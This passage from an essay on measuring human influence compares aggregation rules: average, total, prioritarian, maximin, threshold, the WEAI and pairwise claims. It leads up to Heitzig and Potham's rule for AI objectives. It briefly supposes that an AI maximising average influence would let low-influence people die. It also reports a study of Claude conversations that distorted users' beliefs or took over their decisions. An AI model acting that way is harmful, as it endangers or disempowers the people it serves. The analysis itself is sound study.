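The average rule gives its worst results when people die. If the nine ordinary people in B died, the average among the living would rise from 4.9 bits to 40, far above the average in any of the five futures. An AI system that maximised the average influence of living people would therefore have a reason to let people with little influence die.

Economists know this problem from the study of well-being and poverty. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) quotes Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean", and points out that standard poverty measures have the same defect, because measured poverty falls when a poor person dies. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) gives the example of Botswana, where the share of people in extreme poverty fell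 from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000. Life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6 over the same period, so the poverty rate alone gives a misleading impression of progress.

Baland and colleagues show that reporting deaths separately and then combining them with a figure for the living can give inconsistent results. In their example, two people are born each year and nobody lives beyond two years. The newborns are not poor, but both one-year-olds are. An index that gives equal weight to the poverty rate among the living and the share of people who have died early starts at 0.25. If one of the one-year-olds is dead instead of poor, the index rises to 0.29, so death counts as worse than poverty. If both are dead, it falls back to 0.25, so the second death counts as better than poverty. This happens because the poverty rate and the death rate are shares of different populations.

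Parfit's version of the average principle avoids the problem by averaging over whole lives, so that an early death makes a life go worse. For influence, this would mean counting bit-years. If everyone in B lived to 80 with the influence they have now, the nine ordinary people would have 80 bit-years each and the ruler 3,200, for an average of 392. If the nine died at 40, the average would fall to 356.

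A simpler method is to keep the dead in the list with zero influence. The nine deaths in B then reduce the average from 4.9 to 4, and the total from 49 to 40. The average rule also requires a choice of which dead people to include, because listing everyone who ever lived would bring the average close to zero. Kanbur and Mukherjee suggest including everyone born within a normal lifetime of about 80 years, whether or not they are still alive. Baland and colleagues similarly include people who died before a chosen age and would still be below that age today. The total rule doesn't require this choice, because adding zeros doesn't change the total.

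Counting the dead as zero makes the average rule largely equivalent to the total rule. If the list includes the same people in every future being compared, the average is the total divided by a constant, so both rules rank the futures identically. If people who are never born also counted as zero, the two rules would always agree, and the average rule would imply the Repugnant Conclusion too.

The dead could also be assigned a value other than zero. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2013), in *Measuring poverty without the Mortality Paradox*, examine giving people who died early a fictitious income, and Kanbur and Mukherjee suggest in principle using the income they would have had. This may suit a study of poverty, but it would badly distort a measure of influence, because the nine dead people in B would keep their one bit each and their deaths would not change the score.

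Assigning the dead zero influence is better, but it makes death exactly as bad as living with no influence. Baland and colleagues use an adjustable weight for early death, and argue that losing a year of life must count as at least as bad as living that year in poverty. A similar weight for influence could make death worse than powerlessness, though it would reflect the value of being alive rather than any further loss of influence. Without such a weight, killing the nine ordinary people in B lowers the total by 9 bits, and the total would still go up if the ruler gained 10 bits by killing them.

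## Giving extra weight to people with little influence

The total rule ranks B above A because it counts the ruler's fortieth bit as much as anyone else's first. A prioritarian rule instead converts each person's influence into points before adding:

*W* = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)

The function *f* must be increasing, so that more influence always earns more points. It must also be strictly concave, so that each further bit earns fewer points than the one before. With the square root, for example, a person's first bit earns 1 point, the second earns 0.41 and the fortieth earns 0.08. A then scores 21.2 points and B scores 15.3.

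Concavity guarantees the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. The principle requires that moving influence from a more to a less influential person is an improvement, as long as the giver still has at least as much as the recipient. Economists usually apply it to income, and Heitzig and Potham adopt it as an axiom for power. Suppose Ben has *x* bits, Ana has *y*, which is fewer, and *d* bits move from Ben to Ana. The score changes by

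[*f*(*y* + *d*) − *f*(*y*)] − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *d*)]

The left bracket is the number of points Ana gains, and the right bracket is the number Ben loses. Both measure how much *f* rises over *d* bits, but Ana's range starts at *y* and Ben's starts higher, at *x* − *d*. A concave function rises less over the higher range, so Ana gains more points than Ben loses. Conversely, if *f* is continuous and every such transfer raises the score, *f* must be concave. If it were straight or curved upward over some range, some transfer within that range would not raise the score.

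The principle doesn't determine whether A is better than B. To get from A to B, one could first move 27 bits from the other nine people to the tenth, which makes things worse, and then give the tenth person 3 new bits, which makes things better. Which change matters more depends on how sharply *f* curves.

### Atkinson's family of rules

In "On the Measurement of Inequality" (1970), the economist Anthony Atkinson used a family of concave functions with one adjustable number, ε (epsilon), for the strength of aversion to inequality:

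*f*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or ln *x* when ε = 1

Aaberge (2017) credits the paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, though Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. Setting ε to zero gives the total rule. With ε = 1, a small gain for someone with 4 bits counts 2.5 times as much as the same gain for someone with 10, and with ε = 2 it counts 6.25 times as much.

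Points are hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted them into an "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For A with ε = 1, the average of the logarithms is (9 × ln 4 + ln 10)/10 = 1.478. The average would be the same if everyone had e^1.478 = 4.38 bits, so the equivalent is 4.38 bits, which is also the geometric mean of the ten people's bits. With ε = 2, the equivalent is 10/(9/4 + 1/10) = 4.26 bits. A's actual average is 4.6 bits, so someone with ε = 2 would give up about 7% of A's total influence to have the rest spread equally.

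| Future | Average (ε = 0) | Equivalent, ε = ½ | Equivalent, ε = 1 | Equivalent, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.48 | 4.38 | 4.26 |
| B | 4.9 | 2.35 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 7.35 | 7.12 | 6.77 | 5.58 |

A ranks above B once ε exceeds about 0.05, which is very little aversion. C overtakes A at about 0.4. The order of B and D is harder to settle, because it reverses at about 0.63 and few people have a firm view on whether their own ε is above or below that. E ranks first until ε reaches about 2.7. As ε increases without limit, the equivalent approaches the influence of the least influential person, which is the maximin score.

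In the same family, ε determines when gains for a few can offset losses for many. Suppose the nine ordinary people in A fall from 4 bits to 1. To offset this under the total rule, the tenth person would have to reach 37 bits. With ε = ½ they would have to reach 148, and with ε = 1 about 2.6 million. With ε = 2 no amount is enough, because *f*(*x*) = −1/*x* never rises above zero. So a rule can satisfy Pigou–Dalton and still let one person's gain outweigh any number of losses, if the gain is large enough. Only a function with a ceiling prevents this, and Heitzig and Potham's bounded trade-off rule has one.

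One way to choose ε is to decide how much loss to tolerate in a transfer. Suppose the tenth person in A loses one bit, and only part of it reaches one of the others. With ε = 1, this is an improvement if more than 0.44 bits arrive, and with ε = 2 the threshold falls to 0.19 bits.

### The UN's inequality-adjusted index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) already applies Atkinson's measure to most of the world's countries. Its Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a score between 0 and 1. Because the HDI uses national averages, UNDP also publishes a version that marks countries down for inequality. As UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain, the calculation starts by measuring inequality in each of the three dimensions, with ε = 1:

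*A* = 1 − (geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

For influence in future A, this would be 1 − 4.38/4.6, or 4.7%. The adjusted index is then

IHDI = [(1 − *A*_health) × (1 − *A*_education) × (1 − *A*_income)]^(1/3) × HDI

The worked example in the notes is Nepal in 2023, where inequality was 15.0% in life expectancy, 39.8% in education and 31.9% in income. Adjusting for this inequality lowers Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 29.7%. Iceland, at the top of UNDP's table for the same year, lost 5.0%.

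In a more recent case, Passos (2026) reported in *Brasil chega ao 83º lugar no IDH, mas desigualdade freia avanço* that Brazil's HDI falls from 0.798 to 0.642 after adjusting for inequality, a loss of 19.5%. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by about 0.005 a year before 2020. At that pace, it would take about 31 years to rise by 0.156, the amount Brazil's score loses in the adjustment.

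If an index of influence were built the same way, one person with zero influence would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else had. A prisoner on a fixed timetable, for example, has zero bits, and one such prisoner would reduce a whole country's equivalent to zero at any ε of 1 or above. UNDP avoids this problem for schooling by adding one year to everyone's total before it measures inequality. Adding one bit to everyone's influence would also prevent it, but would weaken the priority for people with little influence. Measured inequality in A would fall from 4.7% to 3.4%.

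UNDP considers the main disadvantage of its index to be that it cannot show whether the same people do badly in health, schooling and income, because the figures for each come from separate sources. If a researcher measured political, economic and domestic influence separately and combined the results in the same way, a society where three people each lacked one kind of influence could get the same score as a society where one person lacked all three.

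### Priority for bits or for options

Bits are logarithms of options, so adding up everyone's bits means adding up the logarithms of their options. Apart from a constant factor, this is Atkinson's rule with ε = 1. The total rule for bits is therefore already a prioritarian rule for options. It counts one more option for someone with 16 as 64 times as important as one more for someone with 1,024, but it still ranks B above A.

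Calling a rule prioritarian means little unless one specifies the unit of benefit. Parfit (1995) argued in *Equality or Priority?* that each extra unit must be a roughly equal benefit no matter who receives it, because otherwise we cannot ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Dollars do not meet this requirement. UNDP's HDI uses the logarithm of income because each additional dollar does less to expand what people can do. That claim is about the size of the benefit, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone cares about distribution.

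If someone prefers bits to options because each extra option helps a person less than the last, then adding up everyone's bits gives no priority to people with little influence. The measure gives them priority only if an extra bit counts for more when it goes to someone who has few.

### Priority and equality

Giving priority to people with little influence is different from valuing equality. On Parfit's "Priority View", benefiting people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms. He compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A concave rule likewise assigns a person with 1 bit the same number of points whether the others have 1 bit or 40.

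Suppose the tenth person in A drops from 10 bits to 4, the same as everyone else. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this change is better in at least one respect, even though it is worse for one person and better for no one. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. His example was blinding the sighted without helping the blind.

A prioritarian can say that levelling down is in no way an improvement. With ε = 1, levelling down reduces A's equally distributed equivalent from 4.38 bits to 4. It also reduces Atkinson's measure of inequality, from 4.7% to zero. A government would therefore have a reason to level down if its target were to minimise measured inequality, but not if its target were to maximise the equivalent.

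Most egalitarians also value people's being better off, so they can reply that levelling down is worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) answered that this isn't enough, because we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about *which* facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection can be resisted. He accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, though he wouldn't blind anybody. Neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who doesn't share its intuition about this case.

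### Whether priority suits influence

Parfit's subject was how well off people are, and influence is different enough that the view may not carry over.

The main reason to give extra weight to people with little influence is that a person's first few choices tend to matter most. Being able to leave a violent home or refuse a dangerous job changes a life in a way that a ruler's fortieth yes-or-no decision does not. This is a good reason for a concave rule, but it is closer to UNDP's reason for using the logarithm of income than to Parfit's reason for priority, because it depends on how much good each bit of influence does. Even the first bit might do little good if it only lets someone choose their lunch.

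Influence is also largely a means to other things, so people with little of it aren't always badly off. A hereditary monarch whose officials arrange every hour of the day might have fewer bits of influence than a poor farmer with a painful illness. A prioritarian rule for influence would give the monarch priority. That may be acceptable in a measure of empowerment, provided nobody treats that measure as showing how well society is doing overall.

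A prioritarian rule could give extra weight to people who have little influence at the moment or to people who have little over their whole lives, a distinction Parfit drew for people who are worse off. A toddler has very little influence now but will probably have an ordinary amount over a lifetime. If the rule is applied to a snapshot, toddlers get more weight than almost anyone else, and letting them overrule their parents on matters such as bedtime would count as a great improvement.

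Some influence is positional: its value depends on how much other people have. If every shareholder's votes double, nobody gains control. Counting outcomes rather than votes handles this case, because each shareholder can still bring about the same outcomes. But it also means that one person's gain often lowers someone else's measured influence. If Ana gets a better lawyer for her dispute with Ben, Ben's chances of winning fall.

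Parfit said that his distinction between equality and priority does not apply to legal and political equality, and that the demand for equality is most plausible there. This seems right for shared decisions, because people who want one vote each usually care about having the same say as everyone else rather than reaching some absolute level of influence. Priority is more convincing for choices about one's own life.

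The most practical worry is that some people would use their influence badly. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system following their rule would be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, because the rule is averse to inequality. That is plausible when the person asking is already powerful, but aversion to inequality can have the opposite effect when the person has little influence. Suppose a prisoner has 1 bit and would have 4 after release, but would then reduce four other people from 4 bits to 3. The release is a loss under the total rule, because the total falls by one bit. With ε = 1 it is a gain, because the prisoner gains 1.39 points and the four victims lose 1.15 between them. Societies deliberately restrict the influence of prisoners and banned drivers, but an anonymous rule cannot include the reasons for doing so.

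### Whether influence at the top is bad in itself

Levelling down looks much less absurd for influence than for eyesight. A constitution that forbids the head of state to jail people without trial removes a power and gives it to no one else, and almost everyone regards this as progress. Some people would go further and say that it is bad in itself for one person to have far more influence than others. Every rule in Atkinson's family is inconsistent with this view, because *f* always increases with a person's influence.

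Defenders of these rules can reply that the ban on arbitrary jailing makes citizens' own options more reliable, so it isn't levelling down. Suppose the nine ordinary people in A each have sixteen options on paper, but the tenth person blocks each one's choice with probability *q*. On Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, each of the nine then has 4 + 2 log₂(1 − *q*) bits instead of 4. Under the total rule, cutting the tenth person to 4 bits and ending the interference is an improvement if *q* is above 21%. The threshold falls to 13% with ε = 1 and 8% with ε = 2. A prioritarian therefore needs less evidence of interference before favouring limits on the powerful.

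Parfit's "Divided World", in which two groups of people don't know that the other exists, suggests a way to test whether the objection is to anything beyond the effects of influence on other people. If the tenth person in A lived on an undiscovered continent and couldn't affect the other nine, it is hard to see what would be bad about that person's 10 bits. If the objection disappears when there is no contact, it was probably an objection to what influence at the top does to other people, and a monotonic rule can accommodate it.

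Power that nobody exercises is still the difficult case. If the tenth person could block everyone's choices but never would, *q* is zero, so the nine keep their full 4 bits and the measure shows no harm. For a related problem, people's dependence on an AI system, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume some small probability that it will start acting at random or even trying to minimise people's power. Making the same assumption about powerful humans would lower the measured influence of everyone they could affect, however kind those powerful humans are. But Heitzig and Potham did not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, so the case for monotonic rules relies on a part of the measure that they have yet to work out.

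## Judging by the least influential: maximin and minimum thresholds

At the far end of Atkinson's family is maximin, which scores a society by its least influential member:

*W* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

C ranks first with a minimum of 4.5 bits, followed by A with 4, D with 2, E with 1.5 and B with 1. D ranks above E even though nine of the ten people have 256 options each in E and only four each in D. This is because maximin depends only on the least influential person, who has half a bit more in D.

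Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next least influential person, gives the same ranking because no two of the futures tie. The two rules can differ over changes that leave the minimum the same. If the tenth person in A gives one bit to one of the others, the minimum is still 4 bits, so maximin counts the transfer as no improvement, contrary to the Pigou–Dalton principle. Leximin counts it as an improvement because the second most influential person now has 5 bits instead of 4.

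Leximin is also separable, unlike maximin. In the town where Ana and Ben can have either 3 bits each or 1 and 6, maximin prefers the even scheme if the other eight residents have 6 bits each, but is indifferent if they have 1 bit each. Leximin prefers the even scheme in both cases.

### The case for the minimum

*A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the philosopher John Rawls, contains the best-known argument for judging a society by its worst-off members. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. He argues that they would first choose equal basic liberties, and then the "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. He measures advantage by "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person wants from life. These include income, wealth, and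 the powers and prerogatives of office, so influence is part of what he wants to distribute.

Rawls thinks it is rational to plan for the worst position when people can't estimate their chances of ending up in it, it might be intolerable, and they care little about gains above a secure minimum. The first two conditions fit influence quite well. Nobody has reliable odds for the futures that AI might bring, and losing nearly all one's influence is hard to reverse, because getting it back takes influence. The third condition fits less well, because someone with the four options that everyone has in D could reasonably care a lot about having more.

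Rawls did not apply the difference principle to political liberties, which he thought everyone should have equally, so he could reject rule by one person even if it raised the minimum. But maximin applied to all influence would rank a dictatorship above C if every subject had 5 bits.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses the starting point from which people should judge gains. Suppose a new technology would give the nine ordinary people in A an extra 0.2 bits each and the tenth person an extra 20. Everyone would gain compared with A, but the nine would have only 4.2 bits each, less than in C. Under the difference principle, the benchmark is equal division, so the nine can object if C is possible. Otsuka explains that gains from an unequal starting point may depend on bargaining power that some people have only because of past injustice.

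The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs comes closest to applying maximin to influence. In *Unjust inequalities* (2021), he considers inequalities unjust if the people with the least "real freedom" have less of it than they could sustainably have under some other arrangement. Real freedom is the actual capacity to do whatever one might wish to do, not just the right to do it. In practice he favours the highest unconditional basic income that a society can sustain, partly provided as services such as health care. Since people receive it whether or not they work, it gives them bargaining power as well as money.

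Some inequality may help the people with least. Van Parijs compares this to feeding a college's rowers better than everyone else, both to reward them after the race and to strengthen them before it. But if the rich use their money to block redistribution, their advantage may reduce the minimum, which is a reason to reject it under maximin. Maximin can therefore justify opposing a concentration of influence before anyone at the bottom has lost out, as long as someone can predict the loss.

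Van Parijs also distinguishes three readings of maximin, which disagree about levelling down. Suppose the tenth person in A falls from 10 bits to 4. On the first reading, only the minimum matters, so the fall makes no difference. On the second, as in Rawls's earliest formulation, inequalities are unjust unless they help the worst-off, so the fall is an improvement. On the third, inequalities are unjust only when they harm the worst-off, so there was no reason to remove this one. Leximin counts the fall as a loss, so someone who accepts Parfit's Levelling Down Objection can still accept leximin.

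### Trivial gains at the bottom

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin is irrational even as a rule for personal decisions. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin rules out the Chicago job, however small the risk.

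His moral objection doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve one severely disabled person's condition, but a society could afford it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education. Similarly, changing E into D takes a total of 54 bits from nine people and gives the tenth half a bit. Maximin would still favour the change if the gain were a thousandth of a bit and a billion people lost influence.

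Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that this argument also counts against that priority. If overriding one person's minor need to meet another person's major need treats the first person as a mere means, then sacrificing the major need to the minor one must be a worse violation.

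Rawls also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of society and not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi pointed out that his own examples are easy to scale up, since a whole health system may have to choose between the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people it would take for one moral principle to give way to another, and I see no good answer to that.

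Van Parijs has a more promising reply. If a society can give two groups either 1 unit each or 2 and 1, it can probably also manage 1.9 and 1.1. Likewise, a society that could become E could probably also help the tenth person. If the other nine gave up 0.1 bits each and the tenth gained only 0.6 of those 0.9 bits, the minimum would rise to 2.1, and maximin would rank the result above D.

This reply works only where people can transfer influence. A person with severe dementia, for example, would still have few options however much influence others gave up. An AI system also has to rank the options it has, which might be only D and E.

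### People with almost no influence in any society

Every real society includes newborn babies and people in comas, who can bring about almost nothing. If we add a newborn with zero bits to each of the five futures, all five have a minimum of zero and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin can still rank them differently, because the newborns tie and the comparison moves on to everyone else. But the tie has to be exact. If the newborn in B had a thousandth of a bit, perhaps because a machine occasionally changed the music when the baby cried, leximin would rank B first.

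Maximin can also count a death as an improvement. If the tenth person in E died, the minimum among the living would rise from 1.5 bits to 8. Counting the dead as zero prevents this, but then maximin gives zero to any society with a dead person on its list. Leximin correctly counts the death as a loss if the lists before and after it include the same people.

Rawls avoids much of this by comparing representative members of social groups over their whole lives, so a baby counts as someone with a lifetime of choices ahead. He also sets aside people who could never take part in social cooperation, and Freeman (2024) similarly understands the difference principle as applying among people who contribute their fair share. Together these steps make the minimum informative again, but the second leaves out some of the people who most need others to protect the few choices they have.

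Averaging over groups can also hide individuals with little influence. Suppose we sort the ten people in each future by influence, put them into five pairs and judge the future by the pair with the lowest average. The lowest pair in E contains the person with 1.5 bits and someone with 8, so its average is 4.75. The lowest pair in C averages 4.5, so E moves from fourth place to first.

### Having enough

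Another response is to ask whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that this is what matters, not whether some people have less than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive but have only forty units between them. If they shared the units equally, all ten would die, but if eight people got five units each, those eight would live. Roger Crisp, in "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003), gave priority only to people who are badly enough off to warrant compassion.

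The simplest threshold rule counts the people who have enough:

| Future | People with at least 2 bits | At least 3 bits | At least 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 2 bits to 3 takes D from a perfect score to the worst possible one. Van Parijs doubts that anyone can say where "enough" begins. He also asks why reaching it should justify giving more to others if the worst-off could have more instead.

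Counting can also direct help to the wrong people. With a threshold of 2 bits, raising someone from 1.9 bits to 2 improves the count, but raising someone from zero to 1.9 doesn't. Van Parijs makes the same criticism of policies that try to minimise the number of poor people, because they favour the least poor over the poorest.

### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method of measuring poverty that partly corrects this fault by also counting how far people fall short. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) applies their method to influence. The US government commissioned the index to track the effects of its Feed the Future programme (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, 2013). Interviewers question a woman and a man from the same household about five areas of life, with ten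 indicators in all. The cut-offs below come from the *WEAI Instructional Guide* (2024), published by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI).

| Domain (20% each) | Indicators | One way to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Input into decisions; autonomy | Acting more from fear of trouble or disapproval than from one's own values |
| Resources | Owning assets; buying and selling them; credit | Having no part in any decision about the household's loans |
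| Income | Control over its use | Helping to earn income but having little or no say in spending it |
| Leadership | Group membership; speaking in public | Belonging to no group |
| Time | Workload; leisure | Working more than 10.5 hours in the previous day |

Indicators within a domain share its weight equally. A woman counts as empowered if the indicators she meets add up to at least 80% of the total weight. If *H* is the share of women who don't reach 80%, and *A* is the average weight of the indicators those women fail, then

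five-domain score = 1 − *H* × *A*

In IFPRI's example from Ghana in 2012, 72.1% of women were not yet empowered, and these women fell short in an average of 40.8% of the weighted indicators. The women's score was 0.705, compared with 0.925 for men. The full index was 0.716, combining the women's score, weighted at 90%, with a measure of parity between women and men in the same household.

Including *A* makes progress below the cut-off count. If a woman who meets 40% of the indicators joins her first group, she reaches 50% and the score rises, though she still isn't classed as empowered. But moving a woman from 70% to 80% removes her whole 30-point shortfall from the calculation, while moving one from 10% to 20% removes only 10 points. An agency that wanted to raise the score with the least effort would still have a reason to start with the women closest to the cut-off.

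The surveys may also miss the women with the least influence. IFPRI usually recommends dropping anyone with a missing indicator, and the Ghana score uses data from only 2,160 of 3,407 women. If women with little say at home are less likely to answer every question, the score is too high. People's expectations also affect the score, because the leisure indicator measures how satisfied they are. In Bangladesh, men were more dissatisfied with their leisure than women, which doesn't necessarily mean they had less of it.

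A similar calculation works for bits, using each person's percentage shortfall from a threshold. With a threshold of 3 bits, one person in ten in E falls short by half, so E scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. D scores 0.67, B scores 0.4, and A and C both score 1. E beats D at any threshold above about 2.06 bits, so this rule usually avoids Harsanyi's objection. The ruler's gains in B also can't make up for everyone else's losses, because bits above the threshold don't count.

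Losses above the threshold don't count either. Everyone in C could lose a third of their influence and the score would still be 1. Gradual disempowerment could therefore go on for a long time before the score fell.

### Counting conversations instead of people

The agriculture index measures how many people fall short. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, instead measured how often conversations with an AI assistant could disempower the user. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

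- The assistant might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user might hand over moral judgments to it.
- The user might hand over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

Distorted beliefs were the most common of the three severe risks, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

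Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting messages the assistant had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since users who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. In separate feedback data, users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, so a high rating isn't good evidence that the user kept control.

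The 0.076% figure is a share of conversations. The study did not track users across conversations, so it can't tell us the share of people at risk. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 conversations each, and 76 of the 100,000 conversations are severe. The share of people affected could be anywhere from 1%, if one person had all 76, to 76%, if 76 people had one each. Applying either a threshold rule or maximin requires knowing how the severe conversations are distributed, because 76 of them could reduce one person's influence far more than a single one would.

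Sharma and colleagues also measure what they describe as outcomes, not capacities, so their study doesn't measure influence. They count people as disempowered if they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is not disempowered in this sense, even if they have almost no influence. Someone who sends a message they didn't mean can count as disempowered even if they were able to write a better one.

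### Comparing claims in pairs

Some philosophers reject adding up people's claims but still consider people other than the worst-off. Thomas Nagel, in "Equality" (1979), suggested comparing individuals' claims in pairs and choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. T. M. Scanlon's "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982) bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If only individuals can object, nine people with small complaints can't combine them into one large complaint.

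If the strength of a claim depends only on the number of bits at stake, pairwise comparison favors the ruler in the move from A to B. Nine people lose 3 bits each and the ruler gains 30, so the ruler's claim is ten times as strong as anyone else's. Pairwise comparison seems to stop many small benefits from outweighing a serious harm to one person, but here the large stake is the ruler's gain. The total rule at least adds the nine losses together. If the ruler gained only 4 bits, the change would fail under the total rule, because the losses sum to 27 bits, but it would still pass under pairwise comparison, because 4 is more than 3.

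Nagel judged claims by their urgency as well as by how much each person stood to gain. He imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family could move to a city where the disabled child can get treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thought the disabled child's claim was more urgent, even if the healthy child stood to gain more.

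For influence, this means giving a claim more weight the less influence the person has. Under pairwise comparison, the extra weight has to be substantial. On Atkinson's scale with ε = 1, a fall from 4 bits to 1 counts for as many points as a rise from 10 to 40, because both are changes by a factor of four. Pairwise comparison therefore favors the nine only if ε is above 1. A prioritarian rule that adds up everyone's points already favors them at an ε of about 0.05.

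Weighted claims also avoid Harsanyi's objection. With ε = 2, a person who falls from 8 bits to 2 loses 0.375 points, while a person who rises from 1.5 to 2 gains 0.17, so E ranks above D. This ranking reverses only when ε exceeds about 3.3.

The difficulty is that pairwise comparison ignores how many people gain or lose. Suppose eight billion people with 4 bits each lose a tenth of a bit, and one more person with 4 bits gains a fifth of a bit. With ε = 2, the person who gains has the strongest claim, so pairwise comparison favors the change even though humanity loses about 800 million bits in total.

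Pairwise comparison can also go round in circles. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must choose among three plans:

| Plan | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Cara (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Going from P to Q costs Ana 2 bits and gives Ben and Cara one each, so Ana has the strongest claim and P is better than Q. Likewise, Ben's claim makes Q better than R, and Cara's makes R better than P. Converting bits into points doesn't remove this cycle, because a fall from 3 bits to 1 is always a bigger change than a rise from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. An anonymous rule would call the three plans equally good, since each has one person at each level. Pairwise comparison therefore can't rank societies consistently, though it can identify who has the strongest objection to a particular change.

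## A rule with limited trade-offs, derived for AI systems

Heitzig and Potham's rule ranks societies consistently, unlike pairwise comparison, and still limits how much one person can lose for the sake of another's gain. An AI system that followed it would estimate how each available action affects people's influence, and would tend to choose actions that lead to a higher combined score. The score at any one moment is

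*P* = −log₂ (2^(−ξ*x*₁) + 2^(−ξ*x*₂) + … + 2^(−ξ*x*ₙ))

where the *x*s are people's influences in bits and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality.

With ξ = 1, each person contributes one divided by their number of options, so someone with 4 bits contributes 1/16 and someone with 10 bits contributes 1/1,024. A larger contribution means less influence, so the rule takes the negative logarithm of the sum to get a score where higher is better.

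| Future | Sum of contributions | Score *P* at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.389 | 1.36 |
| C | 0.442 | 1.18 |
| A | 0.563 | 0.83 |
| D | 2.5 | −1.32 |
| B | 4.5 | −2.17 |

B comes last because each of its nine ordinary people contributes ½, and no gain for the ruler can reduce that. Even in A, the tenth person contributes so little that giving them unlimited further influence could offset a loss of at most 0.0025 bits to each of the other nine.

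### From the axioms to the formula

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham picked this function partly because it was a natural choice for a quantity measured in bits. Their 2026 paper derives it from nine axioms, numbered P0 to P8. The first four are individualism, anonymity, a strict form of monotonicity (with continuity) and separability. The other five are:

- Disempowerment focus (P4): adding a person with unlimited influence doesn't change the score.
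- Delay invariance (P5): if all goals become harder to attain by the same factor, for everyone, the ranking of societies stays the same.
- Pigou–Dalton (P6): transfers to less influential people are improvements, as under prioritarian rules.
- Limited trade-off (P7): some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to an equally influential person.
- Composition additivity (P8): if the population is a single person whose life consists of two unconnected parts, the score for the whole is the sum of the scores for the parts.

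By a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959, P0 to P3 imply that

*P* = *F*(*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ))

for some continuous, increasing functions *F* and *f*. Disempowerment focus determines where *f* ends up. A newcomer with ever more influence must make less and less difference to the sum, so *f*(*x*) approaches zero as *x* grows. Since *f* is increasing, it must be negative for every finite *x*.

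Delay invariance determines the shape of *f*. Because bits are logarithms, making every goal harder by the same factor takes the same number of bits from everyone. The ranking therefore must not change when everyone gains or loses the same number of bits. Atkinson's rules violate this requirement when applied to bits. With ε = 1, giving two people 2 bits and 8 bits is as good as giving them 4 each, because both pairs multiply to 16. If everyone loses one bit, the equal pair becomes better, because its product is 9 and the other pair's is 7.

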